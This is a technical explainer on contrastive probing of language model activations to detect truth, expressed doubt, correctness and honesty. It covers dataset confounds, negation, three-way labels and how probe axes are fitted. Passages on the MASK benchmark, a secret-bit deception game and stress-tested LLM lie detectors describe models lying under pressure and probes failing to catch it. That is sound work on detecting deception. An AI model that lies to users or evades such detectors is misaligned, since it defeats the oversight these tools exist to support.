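# Contrastive probing of language models for truthfulness, confidence and other abstract properties

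## Activations, probes and contrastive labels

Contrastive probing is a method for inferring properties of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. A researcher collects two groups of examples that differ in some property, such as true and false statements, runs the model on all of them, and records its internal numbers. The researcher then looks for a direction that separates the two groups. A new example's position along that direction gives a guess at whether it has the property. Researchers have used this method to look for the truth of statements, the doubt expressed in an answer, the correctness of answers, and honesty. Most use openly released models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot record the internals of a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

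Researchers study a model's activations because its output is unreliable evidence. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that training a model to imitate human text can reproduce human errors, and that training it on human ratings can reward errors the raters miss. Asking the model whether it stands by its answer doesn't solve the problem, because its reply is unreliable for the same reasons.

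### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. This design, called the transformer, usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer adds to every token's vector twice. First, an attention step adds a weighted sum of information from that token and the tokens before it, with more weight on those that match it better. Then a second step adds an update computed from that token's vector alone. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

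An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, so a sentence of eight tokens produces about a million numbers in each model. Individual entries seldom have an obvious meaning.

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the sentence "The city of Hanoi is in Poland.", the vector over "Hanoi" therefore cannot contain any information from the word "Poland". The vectors over "Poland" and the full stop can draw on the whole claim, so if the model works out whether the claim is true while processing the sentence, the result has to be at one of those two positions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave this argument for reading the end of a statement in *Still No Lie Detector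 for Language Models*. The argument shows where a judgement could be, but the architecture does not guarantee that the model makes one.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which positions affect a model's verdict on a statement. They gave a model a false statement, replaced its activation at one position and layer with the activation from a true statement, and measured how far the verdict moved from "false" towards "true". In a 13-billion-parameter model, the swap had an effect at the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop, and the position where the model outputs its verdict. They chose the full stop because the vectors at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether or not they were true. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both positions on a different model, saw little difference, and used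 the last word. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the activation at the full stop summarised the statement for sentences about cities but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary, so researchers need to check which position to use for each model and each kind of text.

Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that early layers process low-level features of the input and that the last layer focuses on predicting the next token, so they tried five layers from the middle upwards. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to model outputs, uses the more common method of trying each layer and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples.

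### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that neuroscience uses a similar method, in which researchers train classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents. Each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a language model's activations are available exactly.

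A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

p = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the activation, θ the list of weights, b the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of three entries, x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights θ = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. This is the probe's probability that the example is positive, and because it is above the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe labels the example positive. The model itself has not computed this probability and does not use it. A real probe on a 4,096-entry activation works the same way, with 4,097 fitted numbers.

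The weights θ also define a direction in the space of activations. An axis is a direction along which one reads or changes a property, and papers often call it a "truth direction" or "linear feature". Not every probe yields a single axis. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier does not, because it is a small neural network with three hidden layers and can draw a curved boundary between the groups.

A successful probe shows that a layer holds information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The information was already in the input, and no layer can add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion. In their image networks, deeper layers gave better probe scores because training had rearranged the information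 into a more usable form. A truth probe that works is evidence of the same kind of rearrangement in a language model. However, a probe can also do well on features that no training has shaped. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

Cosine similarity compares two axes by the angle between them. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value can mean that two axes are related.

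AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly inverted ranking gives 0. If a probe scores two true statements at 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones at 0.7 and 0.6, every true statement outranks every false one, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 labels all four true, so the accuracy is 50%. The probe's axis separates true from false here, but the threshold is too low to do so. This can easily happen when the test examples differ from the training ones.

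Transfer is a probe's performance on examples whose topic, form or task differs from its training data. It can be worse than guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on the wording of statements like "x is larger than y", not on activations. It got every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong, because the cues that had indicated true statements now indicated false ones, and vice versa.

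Steering uses an axis to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αr, where r is the axis and α sets the strength, and checks how the output changes. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. This check is needed because a probe can separate two groups perfectly along an axis that has no influence on the model's output.

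### Labels from a contrast

Contrastive supervision derives the axis from groups of examples whose labels differ in the property of interest. For example, one can subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Names, topics and phrasing vary within each group, but with enough examples, whatever the groups have in common cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference reflects the property and anything else that correlates with it.

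Matched pairs are the strictest form of contrast. Burns and colleagues answered each yes-no question both ways, which gives two texts that are identical except for the answer, exactly one of them true. They trained the probe without labels for which text was true. It only had to assign a high probability to one text and a low probability to the other, with the two adding up to one.

In the broad sense, though, the groups need no pairing. Azaria and Mitchell wrote most of their false statements by taking a value from another row of a table, so that hydrogen has the atomic number 1 in one sentence and 34 in another, but their classifier received only individual sentences marked true or false. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a larger model to score how much doubt the answers to each question expressed. They ranked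 the questions by score and took the top and bottom of the ranking as their groups, so the questions in one group had no counterparts in the other.

These labels also differ in whether they depend on the model. A sentence about hydrogen can be labeled true or false using a table of elements, and that label holds for every model. A doubt score describes the answers a particular model gave to a particular prompt, and another model would sort the same questions differently.

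### Truth, correctness, expressed doubt and honesty

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factuality of declarative statements that the model reads. In this sense, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false because the capital is Canberra, regardless of who wrote the sentence or what a model does with it. "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under this definition, although the answer is right.

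The correctness of a model's own answer is a different label. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is labelled positive for a model that answers "Canberra" and negative for one that answers "Sydney". A correctness probe predicts this label, sometimes from activations at the last token of the question, before the model has answered. Multiple-choice tests make the distinction between truth and correctness less clear. *LUMOS* attaches each of four options to the question, scores every combination with a truth probe and takes the highest-scoring option as the prediction. This measures whether the probe ranks the right option first based on the model's activations, but the model might still pick another option if asked directly.

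If the question is what Australia's capital is, "Sydney" and "Hmm, maybe Sydney" are equally wrong, but the second expresses more doubt. Ji and colleagues define expressed uncertainty, which they call "verbal uncertainty", as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. They distinguish it from semantic uncertainty, which is how much the answers vary in meaning when the model answers the same question repeatedly. A model that answers Sydney, then Melbourne, then Canberra, each time without hedging, has high semantic and low expressed uncertainty. They mainly target this mismatch because a listener can mistake the model's guess for knowledge.

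Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a definition of lying from philosophy, in which a speaker states something it believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true. The test prompts the model neutrally to establish its belief, prompts it again under pressure to deceive, and compares the two replies. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral reply with the facts. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital both times is honest but mistaken. If it names Sydney when prompted neutrally and Canberra under pressure, the second answer could be a lie even though it is correct. The procedure relies on the disputable assumption that a consistent neutral answer is a belief.

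If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the sentence is false, but the model has followed an instruction and deceived nobody. True/false labels don't distinguish this reply from a lie. Azaria and Mitchell use "lying" in their title, but they labeled sentences only as true or false, so their classifier had no information about intent to learn from.

### Origins

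Probing of this kind began in 2016, when Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of networks that classify photographs. In December 2022 Burns and colleagues searched language models for a truth axis using contrastive pairs without truth labels. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell instead trained on labelled sentences from several topics and tested on a topic they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann reported the same year that both approaches failed basic tests of generalisation, and that Azaria and Mitchell's failed even on simple sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets and a simpler probe, whose axis is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Li and colleagues had introduced that difference to the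 field as a steering tool earlier in 2023, before Marks and Tegmark used it as a classifier. In 2025 Ji and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the doubt expressed in a model's wording, using questions instead of true and false statements.

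## How the labelled examples decide which property is found

Fitting a probe uses only the activations and the labels, so the researcher's name for the property does not affect the result. If every true sentence in a training set were also shorter than every false one, an axis for length would fit the labels as well as an axis for truth, and the fitted probe could measure length, truth or a mixture of the two.

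Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example, and called it perfect aliasing. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In ally conversations the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so fitting a probe to one is the same as fitting it to the other. In rival conversations they always differ. A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, an almost perfect inversion that could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model hides the truth when it deceives. But a probe fitted on ally and rival conversations together reached 1.000 on the same activations.

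So the true bit was still readable from the activations. The experiment doesn't show that the model used it, because the bit appears in the prompt and the activations may only carry a copy. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples. And aliasing doesn't always lead to inversion. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so the property found when the labels left the choice open depended on the model.

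### Two collections of true and false statements

True/false datasets have a milder version of this problem, because true statements usually differ from false ones in some other way too. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general science. For the first five topics, they made the false statements by swapping table entries, redrawing if the two values matched. For general science, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped 48 facts that either of them questioned. On topics left out of training, their classifier averaged 71% accuracy for one model and 83% for the other, each at its best layer.

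Swapping values keeps the sentence pattern and most of the vocabulary the same in both groups, but it changes which words appear together as well as whether the statement is true. In one false statement, the whale has a long snout and large ears and is good at digging up termites, a combination of words that seldom occurs. A probe that detected mismatched words would classify this statement correctly without any information about truth.

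Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements, one template per set, and varied the templates so that they could compare sets.

| Set | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of … is in … | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| Negated cities | The city of … is not in … | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word … means … | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) |
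| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word … does not mean … | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) |
| Number comparisons | … is larger than … / … is smaller than … | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | two statements about cities |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | two statements about cities |

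They removed several shortcuts that a probe could use. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with more than one good translation. For the false city statements, they drew each wrong country as often as it occurs in the true ones. Suppose instead that the false sentences drew evenly from all countries, so that 100 true sentences ended in "China" but only 7 false ones did. Then 93% of the sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could score well by recognising the word.

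If each half of a conjunction were true half the time, both would be true only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, independently of the other half, so that half of the conjunctions are true. A probe can still score well on this set without combining the two halves. One that reads only the second half is right whenever both halves are true (50% of cases) and whenever the second is false (29%), for an accuracy of 79%. A score in the seventies is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects whether the whole conjunction is true.

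### Truth and probability

A language model is trained to assign high probability to the text that comes next, so its activations carry a lot of information about how probable a text is. If true statements are also the probable ones, a probe can use probability instead of truth.

Templates that remove other shortcuts may tie truth more closely to probability. Azaria and Mitchell argued that the probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide to truth because it depends heavily on length and on how common the words are. One of their models gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but those sentences differ in length and wording. In a templated set only the names change, so the remaining differences in probability come mostly from how well the last word fits the ones before it. In an affirmative sentence, the word that fits best usually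 makes the sentence true.

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the logarithm of the probability that a 70-billion-parameter model gives it. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 (one quantity falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together). The coefficient was .85 for statements about cities and .95 for statements about Spanish words, but −.63 and −.89 for the negated sets. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false.

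The negated sets therefore test whether a probe follows probability. Marks and Tegmark added a more direct test, a control set called "likely", which contains 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim. They had a model write up to 100 tokens freely, then ended each piece with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. A probe trained on this set learns to separate endings by probability rather than truth. Such probes classified true and false statements accurately on Spanish words, where probability and truth are strongly correlated (r = .95). On other sets, especially those where probability and truth diverge, they did worse than guessing.

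This shows that the models' activations hold information about truth that an axis for probable text misses. But it rules out only next-token probability in ordinary text, and a claim can be plausible in other ways. Steering along the "likely" axis also changes a model's true/false verdicts, even though the axis classifies statements badly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood, particularly on falsehoods that sounded plausible to people of a past era.

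### A feature that tracks truth in one set and falsehood in another

Marks and Tegmark explain the failures on negated statements with a feature they call close association. "Beijing" is closely associated with "China" but not with "Peru", even when the sentence is negated. Close association therefore correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both truth and association, and the association part pushes it toward the wrong answer on negated statements.

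A toy example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose activations have two coordinates, truth and association, and association has the larger values. The axis is the mean of the true examples minus the mean of the false ones. A statement's score is its dot product with the axis, and a positive score means "true". If the examples are all affirmative statements, with a mean of (1, 2) for the true ones and (−1, −2) for the false ones, the axis is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

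| Statement | Coordinates (truth, association) | Score on (2, 4), affirmative only | Score on (2, 0), both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | +10 | +2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | +2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | +6 | −2 |

The affirmative axis classifies both affirmative statements correctly but both negated ones incorrectly, even though one of the two coordinates of every activation is the statement's correct truth value. Pooling the two sets fixes this, because the true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the axis is (2, 0) and all four scores are correct.

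The pool has to be reasonably balanced between affirmative and negated statements. If three quarters of it is affirmative, the axis is (2, 2), and the negated statements are still ranked in the wrong order, with the true one at −2 and the false one at +2. In this example that happens whenever the affirmative share is above 62.5%, so adding a handful of negated statements to a large affirmative set would not be enough.

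How much pooling matters also depends on how strongly the activations vary with association. With association values of 2, the affirmative axis (2, 4) and the negated axis (2, −4) point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.6. With values of 1 they are perpendicular, and with values of 0.2 they nearly coincide, with a similarity of 0.92. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model when they plotted its activations along the directions of greatest variation. In early layers, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for cities and negated cities. In later layers the two directions were perpendicular, and later still they lined up. This may be because the model computes association first and something closer to truth afterwards.

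Number comparisons fit the same account, since the first number is larger in the true "larger than" statements and the false "smaller than" statements. True and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion one. If features like this one distort the axis, training on a set together with its opposite should improve transfer even to unrelated material. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did transfer better to the other datasets, which contain no number comparisons, than probes trained on "larger than" alone.

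Pooling sets of statements cancels a property only if its correlation with truth reverses between the sets. Negating a sentence that everyone believes gives one that nobody believes, so common belief correlates with truth in both the original and negated sets, and pooling them doesn't cancel it. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes probably capture the overlap between what is widely accepted and what is true, because models learn by imitating human text.

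*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses artificial training data, because truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim occurs. Every subject in the data has exactly one correct attribute. Each sequence states two facts, and random noise corrupts some sequences. Whether the first fact is correct helps predict the second, so a model can reduce its training error by inferring from the first fact whether the sequence is truthful. True and false sequences became linearly separable in the model's activations. A truth axis can therefore form when style and topic can't substitute for truth, but we can't conclude from this which property a probe finds in a model trained on ordinary text.

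### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Labelling every statement true or false also assumes that the model has enough information to classify each one. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore define three classes relative to the model. A statement is true if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither true nor false if neither threshold is reached.

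Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what most models were trained on, so the researchers made "neither" statements from invented names. A program counted which short letter sequences follow one another in real names and generated new names with the same statistics, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers discarded any name that turned up in a geographical database or a web search, which left 219 of 500 invented cities and 138 of 250 invented countries. They invented drugs, diseases and nouns in much the same way, but checked the nouns only against word lists. The three datasets cover city locations, medical indications and word definitions, and contain 22,655 statements in total. About half are negated, and 6,252 belong to the "neither" class.

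Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their probes, including a difference-in-means probe, were trained only on true and false statements. To let these probes abstain, the researchers used conformal prediction. This method uses a separate labelled sample to decide which scores count as typical of each label, so that on average a statement's score is typical of its correct label at least 90% of the time. If a score was typical of both labels or of neither, the statement counted as "neither". The two-way probes often failed to abstain. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they classed most statements about invented cities as true or false.

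This result is unsurprising given the training labels. The probe places every activation on a single axis, and nothing in the training pushed statements about invented cities towards the middle. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover these statements either, because they don't resemble the calibration sample. A confident score from such a probe is therefore no evidence that the model has information about the statement.

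The paper's own method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, each separating one class from the rest, and converts their scores into probabilities. It searches all the tokens of a statement, not just the last, for those that best mark the class, and keeps only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." The final probe separates these tokens from all the others. Both sAwMIL and a simpler three-way probe that reads only the last token did substantially better than the two-way probes, so much of the improvement probably comes from the third label. sAwMIL beat the simpler three-way probe in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, and it transferred best between datasets.

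Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis. The effective rank of their "true" and "false" probe axes, which is close to 1 if the two lie on one line and at most 2, was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the simpler probe. But training each class against everything else can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. For example, true statements could lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" at (0, 3). With classes of equal size, the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the rest is (1.5, −1.5), and for the false statements it is (−1.5, −1.5). These axes are perpendicular because both also point away from "neither". The researchers used a different kind of linear classifier, but it has the same tendency. In sAwMIL both axes must also point away from ordinary tokens such as "the city of", which may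 be why its axes are even less opposed. The third class is a useful test, but these numbers don't settle how many axes are needed to represent truth.

Because the names are invented, a probe for "neither" could be detecting only unfamiliar words, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these names need further validation. Their true and false labels still come from databases, so "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" counts as true even though a 3-billion-parameter model may have no more information about PR-104 than about an invented drug.

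### Checks for a contrast set

Some checks don't require a guess about which property might interfere. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, instead of the model's activations. Its accuracy on topics left out of training was 54%, against 71% with the activations. They also shuffled the labels. The classifier reached 86% accuracy on its training data with real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so it could memorise some examples but not most of them. The test examples must also be separate from the training ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept all statements about the same pair of names, such as Riga and Latvia, in one part of the data, including negated statements, so that a probe could not get test examples right by memorising the pair.

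These checks establish that a probe detects something real in the activations, but not what it is. To identify it, researchers have to list the properties that correlate with the label, measure how strongly each one correlates, and find examples where the property and the label don't match. If another model assigned the labels, the list should include that model's labelling tendencies.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such examples for three properties. To separate truth from likelihood, they showed the model a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with questions answered wrongly, which made a wrong answer to the next question the more likely one. To separate it from the belief of a character the model is playing, they described someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. To separate it from obedience,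 they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

Researchers tested nine probes based on earlier work on a 70-billion-parameter model. One was trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements, both affirmative and negated. Its AUROC was 0.98 when truth conflicted with likelihood, as one would hope after pooling affirmative and negated statements, but 0.07 when truth conflicted with obedience. Seven of the other eight probes also scored below 0.5 when truth conflicted with obedience. The remaining probe scored 0.96 on that test, but 0 when truth conflicted with the character's belief.

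The remedy was again to change the training examples. von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, inserted both the right and the wrong answer as the model's reply, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. In these examples the true answer goes against the instruction, and the model is very unlikely to give it. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which the researchers call unsurprising because they designed its training set to break those links. A better test is whether the probe can tell true from false answers when the prompt tells the model to be, for example, a flat-earther. It scored 0.98 on this test, compared with 0.89 for the most similar earlier probe, though the new probe had also been trained on one more topic.

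A probe can pass every test on such a list and still fail one that isn't on it. One of the earlier probes reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". In a 31-billion-parameter model, this probe was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUROC on the separate role-play test was 0.17.

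## How an axis is computed from activations

Once the examples have labels, the researcher picks which activation to read from each one, subtracts what all the activations share, and fits a direction to the rest. Each choice affects the resulting axis. For example, two standard formulas applied to the same activations can give axes that classify half of the examples differently.

### Choosing the layer and token

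Marks and Tegmark made this choice using patching, the swapping experiment described earlier. Their prompt gives the model one true and one false statement, each labeled with its verdict, and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto version into the Chicago version one at a time, reran the later layers after each copy, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), where P is the probability the model gives to each verdict.

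The activations that mattered fell into three groups. Those over the city's name probably encode which city it is. Those at the end of the prompt encode the verdict, since the model's output step turns them directly into words like "true" and "TRUE". The third group lies between these, over the statement's last word and its full stop, and its position suggests that it summarises the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this group represents whether the statement is true. They read the activation over the full stop at the group's latest layer, which was layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they recorded activations for their probes, they left out the two examples with verdicts, so the text didn't prompt the model to evaluate truth.

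However, patching replaces the whole vector, so it copies any information about Toronto in the vector over the full stop along with the truth value. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on some information at that position, but not that this information is the truth value or that it lies along a single direction.

A less compute-intensive way to choose a layer needs only recorded activations and labels. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them for each entry of the activation. For example, if an entry averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the variance between the groups is 1. If the variance within each group is 5, the ratio is 0.2. They then averaged the ratio over all entries in each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, this average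 was highest at layer 12 for several sets of statements, so they used that layer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, computed the ratio for nine tasks, from simple city statements to counting and arithmetic, and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks. Probes for city statements were almost perfect from early or middle layers, while probes for sums like "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate much later. Poulis et al. recommend probing every layer, partly because an axis from an early layer can score almost perfectly on one kind of statement but fail on its negation.

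The best layer to probe varies with the model and the statements. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of one model and got the best results from layer 20 on statements they had written, but from layer 28 on statements the model had generated. They could not explain the difference. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, although middle layers worked better in two of their six models.

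### Centring the activations

Suppose true statements lie at (11, 0) and false ones at (9, 0). The axis from false to true is (2, 0), and the dot products with it are 22 and 18, so a probe that classifies any positive score as true gets every false statement wrong. Centring fixes this by subtracting the overall mean, (10, 0), which moves the groups to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the scores to 2 and −2. The alternative is to fit a constant b along with the weights, as in the formula for the linear probe. Marks and Tegmark centre and leave out the constant. Poulis and colleagues do the same and fit p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where h is the activation, μ the mean of the training activations and w the axis.

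Researchers also have to decide which mean to subtract from the activations. Bürger and colleagues subtract a separate mean for each set of statements, where a set covers one topic and is either affirmative or negated. This keeps differences between sets, such as one about cities and one about animals, from affecting the fit. But if the sets contain different proportions of true statements, their means partly reflect truth value, so subtracting them can remove some of the difference between true and false statements.

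Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones −1 on average, with noise of variance 1. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies 84% of the true statements correctly. If 90% of a test set is true, its mean score is 0.8, and subtracting that mean from every score lowers the average for true statements from 1 to 0.2. The probe then classifies only 58% of them correctly, although the axis is the same. AUROC would not change, since it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Bürger and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional logistic regression to the training statements' scores along a difference-in-means axis to find a better threshold.

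### Fitting with labels

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe. It looks for the θ and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with p = σ(θ·x + b),

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the probe gives p = 0.82, the cost is 0.20 when the statement is true and 1.71 when it is false.

Activations have thousands of entries, and when there are fewer training examples than entries, many directions usually separate the training groups perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Marks and Tegmark object that this direction may differ from the one along which the model represents truth, even when no other feature in the data correlates with truth. This can happen when the model represents an unrelated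 feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction.

They propose the difference in means instead:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The formula has a single solution, and the axis always points from false to true.

In a two-dimensional example, being true moves an activation by (1, 0), and being false moves it by (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, the nuisance, moves it by (2, 2) or (−2, −2), equally often among true and false statements, so the statements form four clusters. Each coordinate also has random noise with variance 1. The nuisance cancels in the averages, so the means are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Their difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. A positive score along an axis is read as "true".

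| Cluster | Centre | Score on (2, 0) | Score on (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, nuisance positive | (3, 2) | +6 | +7 |
| True, nuisance negative | (−1, −2) | −2 | +3 |
| False, nuisance positive | (1, 2) | +2 | −3 |
| False, nuisance negative | (−3, −2) | −6 | −7 |

The difference in means puts two of the four centres on the wrong side, because the nuisance also moves activations along the first coordinate, and by more than truth does. The weights in the last column classify all four correctly. They come from correcting the difference in means for the way activations vary within each group:

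θ = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists how much each pair of coordinates varies together after subtracting each group's mean. In the example, each coordinate has a variance of 5, with 4 from the nuisance and 1 from the noise. The covariance between the two coordinates is 4, so the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 5). The rows of its inverse are (5, −4) and (−4, 5), each divided by 9. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (10/9, −8/9), which points in the same direction as (5, −4). Statisticians have used this method, called linear discriminant analysis, since 1936. With the noise around the centres included, it raises the accuracy in the example from 58% to 77%.

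The correction gives less weight to directions in which statements with the same label vary a lot. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the nuisance direction, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Within each group, the variance is 9 along the nuisance direction and 1 perpendicular to it. Dividing each part by its variance gives (1, 1)/9 + (1, −1), which is again (10/9, −8/9). If activations varied equally in all directions, the correction would only rescale the axis, and both methods would give the same direction.

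Logistic regression behaves like the corrected version. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two give the same direction with unlimited data if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. In the example, if we remove the noise and keep only the four centres, logistic regression gives (1, −1), which is unaffected by the nuisance. This direction classifies better here, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

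On new material, the corrected weights can do worse than the plain difference in means. Suppose statements on another topic have the same truth direction but a nuisance of (0, 2) or (0, −2). The true clusters are centred on (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the false ones on (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The difference in means classifies all four correctly. The corrected weights, (5, −4), get the true cluster at (1, 2) and the false one at (−1, −2) wrong, because they were fitted to a nuisance that these statements don't have. Marks and Tegmark accordingly used the corrected weights only to test a probe on held-out statements from the dataset it was trained on, and used the plain difference in means on every other dataset.

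The covariance is also hard to estimate in practice. For activations with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million different numbers, but the set of city statements has only about 1,500 examples. With fewer examples than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so researchers must use an approximate inverse or add a small constant to the diagonal.

When researchers know what the nuisance is, they can give it an axis of its own. Bürger and colleagues did this for a feature that tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. They approximated each activation as

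a ≈ μᵢ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μᵢ is the mean of the set the statement belongs to, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. They then chose the axes t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared error. If half of the statements are affirmative, t_G is the average of τ times the centred activation. With equal numbers of true and false statements, that is half the difference in means. The remaining axis, t_P, captures whatever reverses under negation. In the earlier toy example with truth and close association, where the affirmative statements alone gave (2, 4), this method gives t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), which separates the two features exactly.

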